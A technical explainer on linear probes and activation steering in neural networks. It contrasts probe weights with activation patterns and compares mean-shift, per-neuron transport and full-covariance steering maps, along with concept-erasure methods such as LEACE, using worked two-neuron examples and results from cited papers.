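The expression in brackets is a number, so the pattern points along Δμ. The separate method therefore correctly identifies the direction in which the concept is written, even though it read the concept poorly.

Filter weights can mislead by being large for an uninformative neuron or zero for an informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier has weights (1, 2), so a channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. For the second error, suppose neuron 1 equals s and neuron 2 equals s plus noise. The probe can read s from neuron 1 alone, so the filter is (1, 0), but both neurons change equally with s, so the pattern is (1, 1). The filter and pattern point the same way for every concept only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and real activations are far from this.

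The two vectors also change differently when the units change. If we double the scale of neuron 1 in the original example, the pattern becomes (2, 0) and the filter becomes (½, −1). Neuron 1 now ranks below neuron 2 by absolute weight, although it carries the same information. Standardising each neuron avoids this problem but doesn't remove the correlations between neurons. In general, if an invertible matrix M transforms the activations, the pattern becomes Ma and the filter becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw.

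Sadeghi and Becker use similar rules to transfer directions between models, with linear maps fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance detection performance. In 11 of 12 cases, the transferred class-mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect.

### Concept vectors in image models

Researchers who study image networks often describe a concept by a concept activation vector, usually the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, replace these weights (the filter) with the pattern. To estimate the true direction of a concept, they made pairs of images with and without it, for example by adding a timestamp to a medical image, and measured how the activations changed. The pattern was closer than the filter to the true direction across all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16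 network and three datasets. The filter separated the two classes better, as the theory predicts.

The choice of vector can change conclusions about what a network uses. A common test, TCAV, takes the dot product of the output's gradient and the concept vector and checks its sign. Suppose the output in the two-neuron example is h₂, so the concept has no effect on it. The gradient is then (0, 1). Its dot product with the pattern (1, 0) is 0, which is correct, but with the filter (1, −1) it is −1, which wrongly implies that the concept lowers the output.

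Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of vector. The encoder's weights act as filters and the decoder's columns as patterns, so Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify its direction.

### How far apart the two vectors are in language models

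Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the gap for 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 reasoning tasks, three late layers and two models. They let a model reason step by step, copied one activation at a time from this run into a run where the model had to answer directly, and recorded whether the answer was now correct. Each probe is a logistic classifier that predicts this outcome from the copied activation.

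| Median cosine similarity | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Pattern and class-mean difference | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and 0.23 to about 77 degrees. The probes performed fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen in the middle of the three layers. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

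The main finding is the large angle between weights and pattern. The 0.99 match between pattern and class-mean difference is less informative, because this match is exact for some probes and should be close for others. The angle was measured in late layers and for an unusual label, so it could differ for simpler concepts such as sentiment.

The probe weights were also less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar sets of weights. Their median cosine similarity was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, against 0.99 for both the pattern and the class-mean difference. Stability is a practical advantage of the separate method. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the class-mean difference requires 4,096 estimates, whereas the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With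 fewer examples than dimensions, the within-class covariance matrix has no inverse, and a joint probe needs regularisation.

### Ranking neurons for an intervention

Antverg and Belinkov asked in 2021 whether the neurons that best reveal a grammatical attribute are also the ones a model uses. They compared neuron rankings from a linear probe, the greedy Gaussian probe and Probeless. Their main model was multilingual BERT, an early language model with 768 dimensions per layer, and they tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

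They first trained classifiers on the top neurons from each ranking. The Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons and the linear ranking for large ones, while Probeless usually did worse than both. But these accuracies depended heavily on the classifier. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with randomly chosen neurons than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked neurons. The Gaussian classifier was also better at learning random labels for words, which suggests that it relied more on memorisation.

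They then intervened in English, Spanish and French. To change a word from singular to plural, for example, they moved the selected neurons from the singular mean toward the plural mean, taking larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. An intervention succeeded if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table shows the success rate at the point where moving more neurons stopped helping much, with the number of neurons in parentheses.

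| Attribute and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |

Probeless had the highest success rate in five of the nine combinations that Antverg and Belinkov report in their main results, and it never needed more neurons than the other rankings. However, the test shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, which favours Probeless because it selects the neurons where this difference is largest. Probeless therefore tends to produce a larger total shift with the same number of neurons.

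Probeless also picked neurons that serve other attributes. For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving its top 50 neurons made 49% of predictions wrong, but only 37% were the intended kind of change. A formula from Fel and colleagues suggests why. For a balanced concept, a neuron's squared class-mean difference equals

4 × (squared correlation with the concept) × (variance of the neuron).

A neuron can therefore rank highly because it varies a lot for any reason, even if its correlation with the concept is modest.

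The type of intervention mattered even more than the ranking. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero produced an error rate of only 1% and no intended changes. In most cases, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2 did not affect the output.

Fan and colleagues later confirmed that classifier accuracy is a weak test of a ranking. A part-of-speech classifier using 30 BERT neurons averaged 95% accuracy when an L2-regularised probe chose the neurons, 92% when Probeless chose them, and 81% when they were chosen at random. With 100 randomly chosen neurons, accuracy was 92%.

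One study measured how much the top neurons from different methods overlap, on the assumption that neurons found by several methods are more informative. Probeless agreed most with the others, with an average overlap of 0.27, while the Gaussian method scored 0.09 and a random choice 0.02. But agreement may be the wrong standard for a joint method. Once a greedy search has picked a neuron, adding a near copy improves the set little, whereas scoring neurons separately ranks both copies highly. A low overlap could partly reflect this difference in purpose.

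### Reading directions and steering directions

In the two-neuron example, adding the pattern (1, 0) to the activation raises the signal by 1. Adding the filter (1, −1) gives (s + n + 1, n − 1), which is the activation for a signal of s + 2 and noise of n − 1. The filter raises the signal by 2, but it also changes whatever the noise represents. If we check the result with the same probe, the filter will look better, because a probe's reading rises fastest along its own weight vector. A fair comparison has to measure the model's behaviour and keep the side effects equal.

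Sadeghi and Becker did this for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They built a family of directions,

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

rescaled to unit length. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a large λ gives the class-mean difference. In the two-neuron example, the family is proportional to (4 + λ, −4), so it runs from (1, −1) to (1, 0). They measured how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly it steered the model. For steering, they chose each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same average amount.

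In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering differed from the best one for probing and was closer to the class-mean difference. Across ten depths in each model, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 cases. This is good evidence that the two tasks need different vectors, at least for these two concepts and models of this size.

It doesn't show that the class-mean difference is optimal. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger effect, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. Using part of the covariance may therefore improve steering vectors somewhat.

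The distinction also matters when researchers use a direction during training. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers on features from DINOv2, an image model, to tell land birds from waterbirds. In the training images, the background always matched the type of bird, so relying on it caused no training errors. They added a penalty for relying on a background direction and tested a range of directions from the probe direction to the class-mean difference and beyond.

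With the probe's direction, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly as the direction moved toward the class-mean difference, and levelled off around it. In the main experiments, which used the same fixed features, penalties along the class-mean difference gave more than 94% accuracy.

The two-neuron example shows how a penalty along the filter can fail. Suppose we require the classifier's weights to be at right angles to the filter (1, −1). The weights (1, 1) satisfy this, but their output is s + 2n, which still depends on s. Requiring the weights to be at right angles to the pattern (1, 0) instead allows only multiples of (0, 1), whose output does not depend on s.

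### What the class-mean difference misses

The class-mean difference treats concepts separately as well as neurons, which causes problems when concepts occur together. Suppose 30% of photos with a beard also show a necktie, compared with 10% of photos without a beard. Under the linear model, the class-mean difference for "beard" is then

v(beard) + 0.2·v(necktie),

even if the network stores the two concepts at right angles. Steering toward "beard" with this vector also adds a bit of necktie. Balancing the examples would solve this problem. So would a regression that predicts the activations from both labels at once, since it estimates each concept's contribution while accounting for the other.

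Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this kind of overlap in networks trained on photos of celebrities, where concepts that often occurred together had similar patterns. They trained all the concept vectors together, with a penalty for vectors that were not at right angles to each other. The vectors became almost orthogonal and still separated classes nearly as well. But separating classes tests reading, so this result doesn't show that the new vectors are better for writing. The overlap may also be real, as with "December" and "Christmas", in which case forcing the vectors apart would move them away from the true patterns.

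A direction that separates two classes well may still give no control over the behaviour of interest. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on trivia questions. Their probes predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.73. They then steered along the difference between the class means, computed after reducing the activations to their main principal components. None of the six steering strengths they tried corrected any wrong answers in any model.

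The intervention covered only one layer and one token position, so a broader one might do better. A simpler explanation is that the difference between right and wrong answers, averaged over hundreds of questions, may represent something like confidence. Making a model more confident doesn't supply a fact it never learned, such as a country's capital.

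## Building a steering intervention: mean shift, one map per neuron or a full covariance map

The difference between class means is a good default for steering, but adding it moves every activation by the same amount. That is enough if two kinds of text differ only in their average activations. They may also differ in how much each neuron varies, or in which neurons vary together. Some interventions try to correct these differences too, but they have more to estimate, so they need more data.

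Let μ_a and Σ_a be the mean and covariance matrix of activations in the source class, such as toxic text, and let μ_b and Σ_b be those of the target class, such as non-toxic text.

### Adding the difference of means

The simplest intervention is a mean shift:

h → h + μ_b − μ_a.

Many popular steering methods use a mean shift, including contrastive activation addition (CAA), which estimates the means from pairs of contrasting prompts. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) justifies this choice by showing that, of all affine maps that move the source mean to the target mean, the mean shift changes the activations least in average squared distance.

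Any map that moves the mean from μ_a to μ_b changes the activations by μ_b − μ_a on average. The average squared length of a set of vectors is never smaller than the squared length of their average, and the two are equal only if all the vectors are the same. So adding μ_b − μ_a to every activation gives the smallest average squared change.

This argument holds even if the neurons are strongly correlated. But the mean shift leaves the covariance at Σ_a, so it reproduces the target's covariance only if Σ_a = Σ_b, that is, if the neurons have the same variances and correlations in both classes.

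### One map per neuron

Linear-AcT, the method from *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, gives each neuron its own slope and offset:

hᵢ → ωᵢhᵢ + βᵢ.

To fit the map for one neuron:

1. Run the model on n source texts and n target texts, and record the neuron's value for each text, averaged over tokens.
2. Sort both lists, then pair the smallest source value with the smallest target value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.
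3. Fit a straight line through the pairs by least squares.

Sorting comes from optimal transport, which looks for how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement. When each value is a single number and movement is measured by squared distance, the best way keeps the values in order. Values are therefore matched by rank, so the texts don't need to come in pairs.

The slope follows from the least-squares problem, which is to minimise Σ(b − ωa − β)² over the sorted pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, where m_a and m_b are the means of the two lists. Let ã and b̃ be the sorted values minus their means. What remains is to minimise Σ(b̃ − ωã)². Its derivative is zero when Σã(b̃ − ωã) = 0, so

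ω = Σãb̃ / Σã².

Suppose the source values are 0, 1 and 2, and the target values are 3, 5 and 7. The centred values are −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2, so ω = 4/2 = 2 and β = 5 − 2 = 3. The map 2a + 3 turns the source values into 3, 5 and 7, while a mean shift would give 4, 5 and 6. An early version of *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* has Σb̃² in the denominator of ω, which would give a slope of ½ and the values 4.5, 5 and 5.5. The published version has the correct formula.

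The slope also equals ρσ_b/σ_a, where σ_a and σ_b are the neuron's standard deviations in the two classes and ρ is the correlation between the two sorted lists. If the distributions have the same shape, as when both are Gaussian, then ρ = 1 and the slope is σ_b/σ_a. If the shapes differ, ρ is below 1 and the transported values are slightly less spread out than the target values. Linear-AcT reduces to a mean shift when every slope is 1, for example when each neuron has the same spread and shape in both classes.

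Linear-AcT can intervene on many layers. It fits the maps in layer order, rerunning the model with the earlier maps in place, because changing one layer changes the inputs to the next. A strength λ between 0 (no change) and 1 (full transport) mixes the original activation h with the transported activation T(h), giving (1 − λ)h + λT(h). When the goal is to remove a concept, the method by default leaves a neuron unchanged if its value falls outside the range seen in the source texts, where the fitted line is least reliable.

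The paper also tests a version with every slope fixed at 1, which is a mean shift fitted by the same procedure, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the slopes. The first two rows show the percentage of toxic continuations, so lower is better. The last two show accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions.

| Test | No steering | Mean shift | Linear-AcT |
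|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma-2 2B | 4.17 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3 8B | 5.80 | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemma-2 2B | 21.1 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3 8B | 25.5 | 32.9 | 33.2 |

The slopes made almost no difference to toxicity. On TruthfulQA they helped a little, though only Gemma's gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit of steering here came from shifting the means.

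The slopes seem to make the strength easier to set. In tests that steered Gemma-2 2B to write about seven concepts, such as football and clouds, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where a median of 87% of sentences contained the concept. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5, which a user would have to find by trial and error. Linear-AcT also worked best at a strength of 1 in two image generators. In one of them, SDXL, it raised the share of images in a requested style from about 12% to about 95%.

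### The full covariance map

According to its paper, Linear-AcT "assumes a linear transport between i.i.d. activations", where i.i.d. means independent and identically distributed. The assumption of identical distributions is harmless because Linear-AcT gives each neuron its own slope and offset. Independence matters more, because separate maps don't capture how neurons vary together.

Singh and colleagues derive a map that uses this information. They call it MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals":

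h → μ_b + W(h − μ_a), with W = Σ_a^(−1/2) (Σ_a^(1/2) Σ_b Σ_a^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_a^(−1/2).

Here M^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is M. W is the only symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues that satisfies WΣ_aW = Σ_b, which means it turns the source covariance into the target covariance. Among all affine maps that match both the mean and the covariance, the map that uses W changes the activations least. If both classes are Gaussian, it is also the optimal transport map.

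The equation WΣ_aW = Σ_b shows when the simpler interventions are enough:

- If Σ_a = Σ_b, the identity matrix solves it, so the full map is just a mean shift.
- If the variances differ but the correlations are the same, the solution is a diagonal matrix with entries σ_b/σ_a. For Gaussian activations, these are exactly the slopes of Linear-AcT.

So Linear-AcT doesn't need the neurons to be independent. They can be highly correlated, as they usually are in real models, without causing any problem for separate maps, but these maps fall short of the full map when the correlations change between the source and the target.

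### When only the correlation differs

Suppose two neurons are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. Their correlation is +0.8 in the source and −0.8 in the target:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Variance along (1, 1)/√2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance along (1, −1)/√2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The means are equal, so the mean shift is zero. Each neuron also has the same distribution in both classes, so its transport map is the identity, with slope 1 and offset 0. Allowing curved maps for each neuron wouldn't change this.

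The full map has to multiply the first diagonal direction by √(0.2/1.8) = 1/3 and the second by √(1.8/0.2) = 3. In the original coordinates, this is the matrix

W = (5/3, −4/3; −4/3, 5/3),

where the semicolon separates the rows. It sends (1, 1), a typical source activation, to (1/3, 1/3), and it sends (1, −1), which is unusual in the source, to (3, −3).

A difference like this can affect what the network does. If a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂), its average value is about 0.76 on source text and 0.25 on target text. The full map lowers the average to 0.25, while the per-neuron maps leave it at 0.76.

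Separate maps could solve this problem, since flipping the sign of h₂ also turns a correlation of 0.8 into −0.8. But fitting one neuron at a time gives no reason to flip a sign, and Linear-AcT's slopes can't be negative because it pairs sorted values. The flip also changes the activation more, by an average squared distance of 4 compared with 1.6 for the full map.

Unlike the mean shift and the full map, Linear-AcT depends on how we rotate the coordinates. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, they are uncorrelated in both classes, and Linear-AcT finds the slopes 1/3 and 3, which gives the same result as the full map. This dependence is a bit awkward in the residual stream, where the axes are nearly arbitrary. Principal components of the pooled data wouldn't reliably find the right rotation, because in an equal mixture of the two classes the correlations cancel and every direction has variance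 1.

### Does matching the covariance help in practice?

Singh and colleagues compared the mean shift with the full map on short biographies. They steered the representations of men's biographies toward those of women's biographies, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly, combined over 28 professions. The table shows this gap, with the classifier's overall accuracy in parentheses.

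| Model | No steering | Mean shift | Full map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

The full map reduced the gap more in all three models and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The mean shift had very little effect for BERT and Llama. Biographies of the same gender can still cluster together when the means are equal, and the full map removed this bias too. After the full map, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender label, as expected by chance in this dataset.

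However, this test used a classifier trained on steered representations, so it shows what the representations contain, not how a language model behaves. In a second classification test on tweets in two dialects of English, the mean shift and the full map reduced bias about equally.

The evidence on text generation is more mixed. In GPT-2 large, the probability that a prompt led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.25 to 0.16 with the mean shift and to 0.09 with the full map. But the text also became less natural: its perplexity, which measures how poorly a larger model predicts it, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the mean shift and to 30.7 with the full map. A stronger mean shift might have reached a similar trade-off. Linear-AcT's results suggest that strength matters a lot for mean shifts, so a fair comparison would tune both methods to the same perplexity.

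These comparisons include matching the means and matching the whole covariance matrix, but not matching only the variances. Some of the full map's advantage could therefore come from changing the spread of individual neurons, which Linear-AcT can also do.

A steering intervention also needs a way to choose which activations to steer, because the formulas are meant for source activations and can push those already in the target class too far. Singh and colleagues chose which biographies to steer using a small neural network that identified gender correctly 96.8% of the time. During text generation, they steered an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one.

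### How much data each map needs

At a width of 4,096, the three interventions differ enormously in size.

| Intervention | Statistics it matches | Numbers in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Means | 4,096 |
| Linear-AcT | Each neuron's mean and approximate spread | 8,192 |
| Full map | Means, variances and correlations | About 17 million |

Since W is symmetric, only about half of the 17 million numbers are distinct. Researchers typically fit steering interventions on a few hundred texts, which is fewer than the number of neurons, so the source covariance matrix has no inverse and the full map doesn't exist.

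Having more texts than neurons generally makes the estimated covariance matrix invertible, but the estimate can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and we collect 16,384 Gaussian activation vectors from 4,096 neurons. The estimated variance of a single neuron is typically off by about 1%, but the estimated variances across all directions range from about 0.25 to 2.25, a standard result of random matrix theory. A full map fitted to these estimates would stretch some directions and shrink others to correct differences that exist only in the sample.

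The Linear-AcT paper gives a similar reason for using one-dimensional maps. The amount of data needed to estimate a general transport map grows very quickly with the number of dimensions (the curse of dimensionality). Errors can also build up, because the method fits each layer's map to activations that earlier maps have already changed. The Gaussian map needs less data than a general one because it depends only on means and covariances, but it still needs many more samples than separate one-dimensional maps.

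A full covariance map also takes much more memory than one map per neuron. Linear-AcT needs slightly less than 1 MB for 52 sets of activations in Gemma-2 2B, each with 2,304 neurons. Storing a full matrix for each set would take about 1.1 GB at the same precision. At a fixed strength, either kind of map can be merged into the weights of a preceding linear layer if nothing nonlinear lies between them, so it adds no overhead when the model runs.

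One compromise is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting the map. Singh and colleagues used principal components to cut Llama-2's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 768. This makes the map much easier to estimate, but it means they measured the benefit for Llama-2 in the biography test on the reduced vectors.

Before fitting a full map, it would make sense to check whether correlations differ between the source and target texts. An investigator could compare the correlation matrices of the two sets, then do the same for two random groups of source texts of the same sizes. If the source and target matrices differ no more than those of the random groups, the data give no reason to prefer the full map.

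### Training separate maps together

LinEAS, introduced by Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, treats neurons within a layer separately but fits all the layers jointly. Like Linear-AcT, it gives each neuron a slope and an offset. But instead of fitting one layer after another, it trains all the maps at once by gradient descent, so the fit of an early map can reflect its effects on later layers.

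The training loss compares steered source activations with unsteered target activations. At each layer, it is

(1/n) Σⱼ Σᵢ (uᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ)²,

where uᵢⱼ is the i-th smallest steered source value of neuron j and vᵢⱼ is the i-th smallest target value. The total loss is the sum over layers. For each neuron, this is a squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, the cost of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other. LinEAS takes this choice from Linear-AcT, and the case for it is even stronger here because the method can work with only 32 source and 32 target sentences. A covariance matrix estimated from 32 sentences would have at most 31 directions with any variance.

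With this small amount of data, LinEAS cut toxicity in Gemma-2 2B by a factor of 5.5. On Gemma-2 2B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched or beat fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, even though the fine-tuning used the test's own toxicity classifier as the reward. An added penalty can push most slopes to 1 and most offsets to 0, which leaves those neurons unchanged. With this penalty, Rodríguez and colleagues improved on earlier methods while intervening on 100 or even 1,000 times fewer neurons.

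Joint training across layers may also partly make up for ignoring correlations within a layer. In the example with opposite correlations, the loss at the first layer is already zero, and Linear-AcT wouldn't change the two neurons at all. But the next layer contains the neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂), which averages 0.76 before steering and 0.25 in the target. With joint training, this difference adds to the total loss, and gradient descent can reduce it by changing the slopes of h₁ and h₂. Shrinking both neurons would bring the average closer to the target, but it would also distort their individual distributions.

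### Using the covariance to choose a vector

Another option is to add a fixed vector chosen using the covariance, such as the weight vector of Fisher's linear discriminant. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that this vector has the same direction as the mean difference when the spread within classes is equal in all directions. Otherwise it is a filter, and Sadeghi and Becker's results support using directions closer to the mean difference.

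Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use the covariance for a different purpose. Their method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), tries to remove incidental properties of the examples, such as topic or style, by comparing the target concept with many other concepts:

1. Average the mean activations of all the concepts to get a grand mean, and let δ be the target concept's mean minus the grand mean.
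2. For each concept c, compute its scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − grand mean)(h − grand mean)ᵀ over its examples.
3. Subtract r times the average scatter of the other concepts from the target's scatter.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of the resulting matrix with the largest eigenvalues, and project δ onto the space they span.

The last step keeps the parts of δ along which the target concept has a lot of scatter and the other concepts have little. Suppose, for example, that neuron 1 represents the target concept and neuron 2 represents the text's topic. The examples are skewed toward one topic, so δ = (1, 1). Within the target class, the neurons are uncorrelated and have variances 0.5 and 0.25. Adding δδᵀ gives the target's scatter matrix, with rows (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.25). The other concepts vary a lot by topic, so their average scatter matrix has 0.5 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros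 elsewhere.

With r = 1, the difference has rows (1, 1) and (1, −2.75). Its top eigenvector points along (4, 1), and projecting δ onto it gives about (1.18, 0.29). The topic component was as large as the concept component in δ, and is a quarter as large after the projection.

Xenos and colleagues ran a similar test in a real model. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and chose training examples so that about 90% came from one group of topics. Steering with δ alone scored 0.306, compared with 0.565 when the topics were balanced, a drop of 46%. With the projection, the score was 0.543, 12% below its balanced level. The steering vector's cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.85 without the projection and 0.07 with it. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction gave a score of 0.583, so the projection achieved most of this benefit without the labels.

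This is good evidence that the covariance can remove an unwanted topic. But the planted skew was extreme, so the gain should be smaller for carefully balanced examples.

The main comparison covered three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks, for a total of 12 settings. CCS scored higher than all six other steering methods in every setting. The table shows seven of the 12 settings. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2, and scores on the other benchmarks run from 0 to 100.

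| Benchmark and model | Mean difference (CAA) | Linear-AcT | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality, Llama-3.1 | 75.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Personality, Qwen3 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Personality, Gemma-2 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Emotion, Qwen3 | 61.9 | 50.9 | 80.1 |
| Emotion, Gemma-2 | 78.9 | 51.6 | 89.4 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-2 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 92.2 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

Linear-AcT almost tied with CCS on personality traits in Llama. The personality scores include only steering strengths at which fluency and relevance to the prompt both reach at least 85 out of 100. When Xenos and colleagues raised this threshold to 90, Linear-AcT did better than CCS, improving on the unsteered models by an average of 25%, compared with 17% for CCS. But Linear-AcT's average leaves out one trait in Gemma because no strength met the threshold, while CCS met it for all five traits.

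Part of CCS's advantage comes from tuning, because the researchers chose k and r separately for each concept and most of the other methods have no comparable hyperparameters. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, CCS still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 settings. The exceptions were personality traits in Llama and Gemma. In a blind study on AxBench, 23 raters preferred CCS's output in 58% to 67% of the comparisons with each alternative.

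Some of the gain comes from a change to the means alone, because CCS also replaces the usual comparison class with the grand mean. On AxBench, adding the projection to an ordinary mean difference raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36, but adding it to the difference from the grand mean raised it by only 0.17 to 0.19, so the two changes probably correct some of the same problems. An investigator with data on many concepts could try the grand mean first, since it requires no covariance matrix.

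CCS needs enough examples of each concept to estimate the scatter matrices, and Xenos and colleagues warn that it may become unreliable with very little data. In their tests, using 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the benefit. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method on AxBench, but CCS did better than prompting on the other three benchmarks.

CCS uses covariance to refine a steering vector, but it then adds the same vector to every activation, so it can't change how neurons vary together. In the example with opposite correlations, δ is zero, so CCS does nothing. MiMiC can correct the correlations, but it reproduces any difference between the source and target examples, including topic.

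### Erasing and switching concepts

Sometimes the goal is to remove a concept from the activations, for example so that a classifier can't use gender. A common approach is to project out the mean difference Δμ = μ_b − μ_a. With û as the unit vector along Δμ and activations centred at zero, this is

h → h − (û·h)û.

The projection gives both classes the same mean, so no linear probe can predict the concept better than by guessing. But it may remove more than necessary. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds the affine map that achieves the same goal with the smallest average squared change. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, give its general formula. For a concept that is either present or absent, and an invertible overall covariance matrix Σ, it simplifies to

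h → h − Δμ · [ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ],

where μ is the overall mean. The numerator reads the concept with the filter, Σ⁻¹Δμ, and the map then subtracts that amount along the pattern, Δμ.

In the earlier example, h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, where s is ±1 and n has variance 4. The mean shift Δμ is (2, 0), but Σ⁻¹Δμ is (2, −2).

| Method | New activation | Average squared change | Can a linear probe still read s? |
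|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the mean difference | (0, n) | 5 | No |
| Project out the probe's direction | (n + s/2, n + s/2) | 0.5 | Yes |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 | No |

Projecting out the mean difference sets the first neuron to zero, which also deletes its copy of n. This does unnecessary damage if n represents other concepts that the network reads from that neuron. Projecting out the probe's direction changes the activation least but doesn't erase the concept, since a new probe could still recover s with about 60% accuracy. LEACE removes exactly s and leaves n in both neurons.

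Gaintseva and colleagues prove that ordinary projection is the same as LEACE when the activations have mean zero and their covariance matrix Σ is the identity. More generally, for centred activations, the two agree whenever Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, so ordinary projection is already optimal in that case.

LEACE is weaker than MiMiC in one respect, because it guarantees only equal means. In the biography test, its bias gaps were 0.137 for BERT, 0.093 for GPT-2 and 0.133 for Llama-2, close to the mean shift's results and higher than the full map's. It would also leave the example with opposite correlations unchanged, because the means there are already equal. No linear probe can therefore tell the classes apart, although the product h₁h₂ still provides information about the class.

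Erasure can also be the wrong goal for steering. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce more toxic text. Gaintseva and colleagues therefore extend LEACE to switch a concept instead of erasing it. Their first version, LEACE-Switch, subtracts twice as much as LEACE. In the two-neuron example, it changes (s + n, n) to (n − s, n), which reverses the concept and keeps the noise. The usual way to reverse a concept is to reflect the activation along the mean difference, which gives (−s − n, n). This also reverses the noise in the first neuron, so the noise no longer cancels when a later layer computes h₁ − h₂.

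LEACE-Switch assumes that every example belongs either to the concept or to its opposite, and it switches each into the other. This isn't suitable for turning one concept into another, such as cats into dogs, when most of the data concern neither. MidSteer, the more general method in the paper, can switch concepts in one direction only and aims to disturb everything else as little as possible. Gaintseva and colleagues report that both methods switch concepts more reliably than ordinary steering does, in both language models and image generators.

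Even these joint methods apply one affine map to all the activations they steer. If the source activations form several clusters, each cluster may need a different map.

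## Steering concepts that need more than one dimension

When we add one vector to every activation, we assume that moving toward a concept requires the same change from any starting point. This assumption fails when a concept's values lie on a circle or a curve, and it can fail when its examples form several clusters.

Suppose a network places the seven weekdays at equal distances on a circle of radius 1:

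| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither coordinate is meaningful on its own. The first is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The second differs for every day, but sorting by it gives the order Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, and rotating the axes would change that order. The covariance matrix doesn't reveal the circle either, because the two coordinates have equal variances and zero covariance when all days are equally common.

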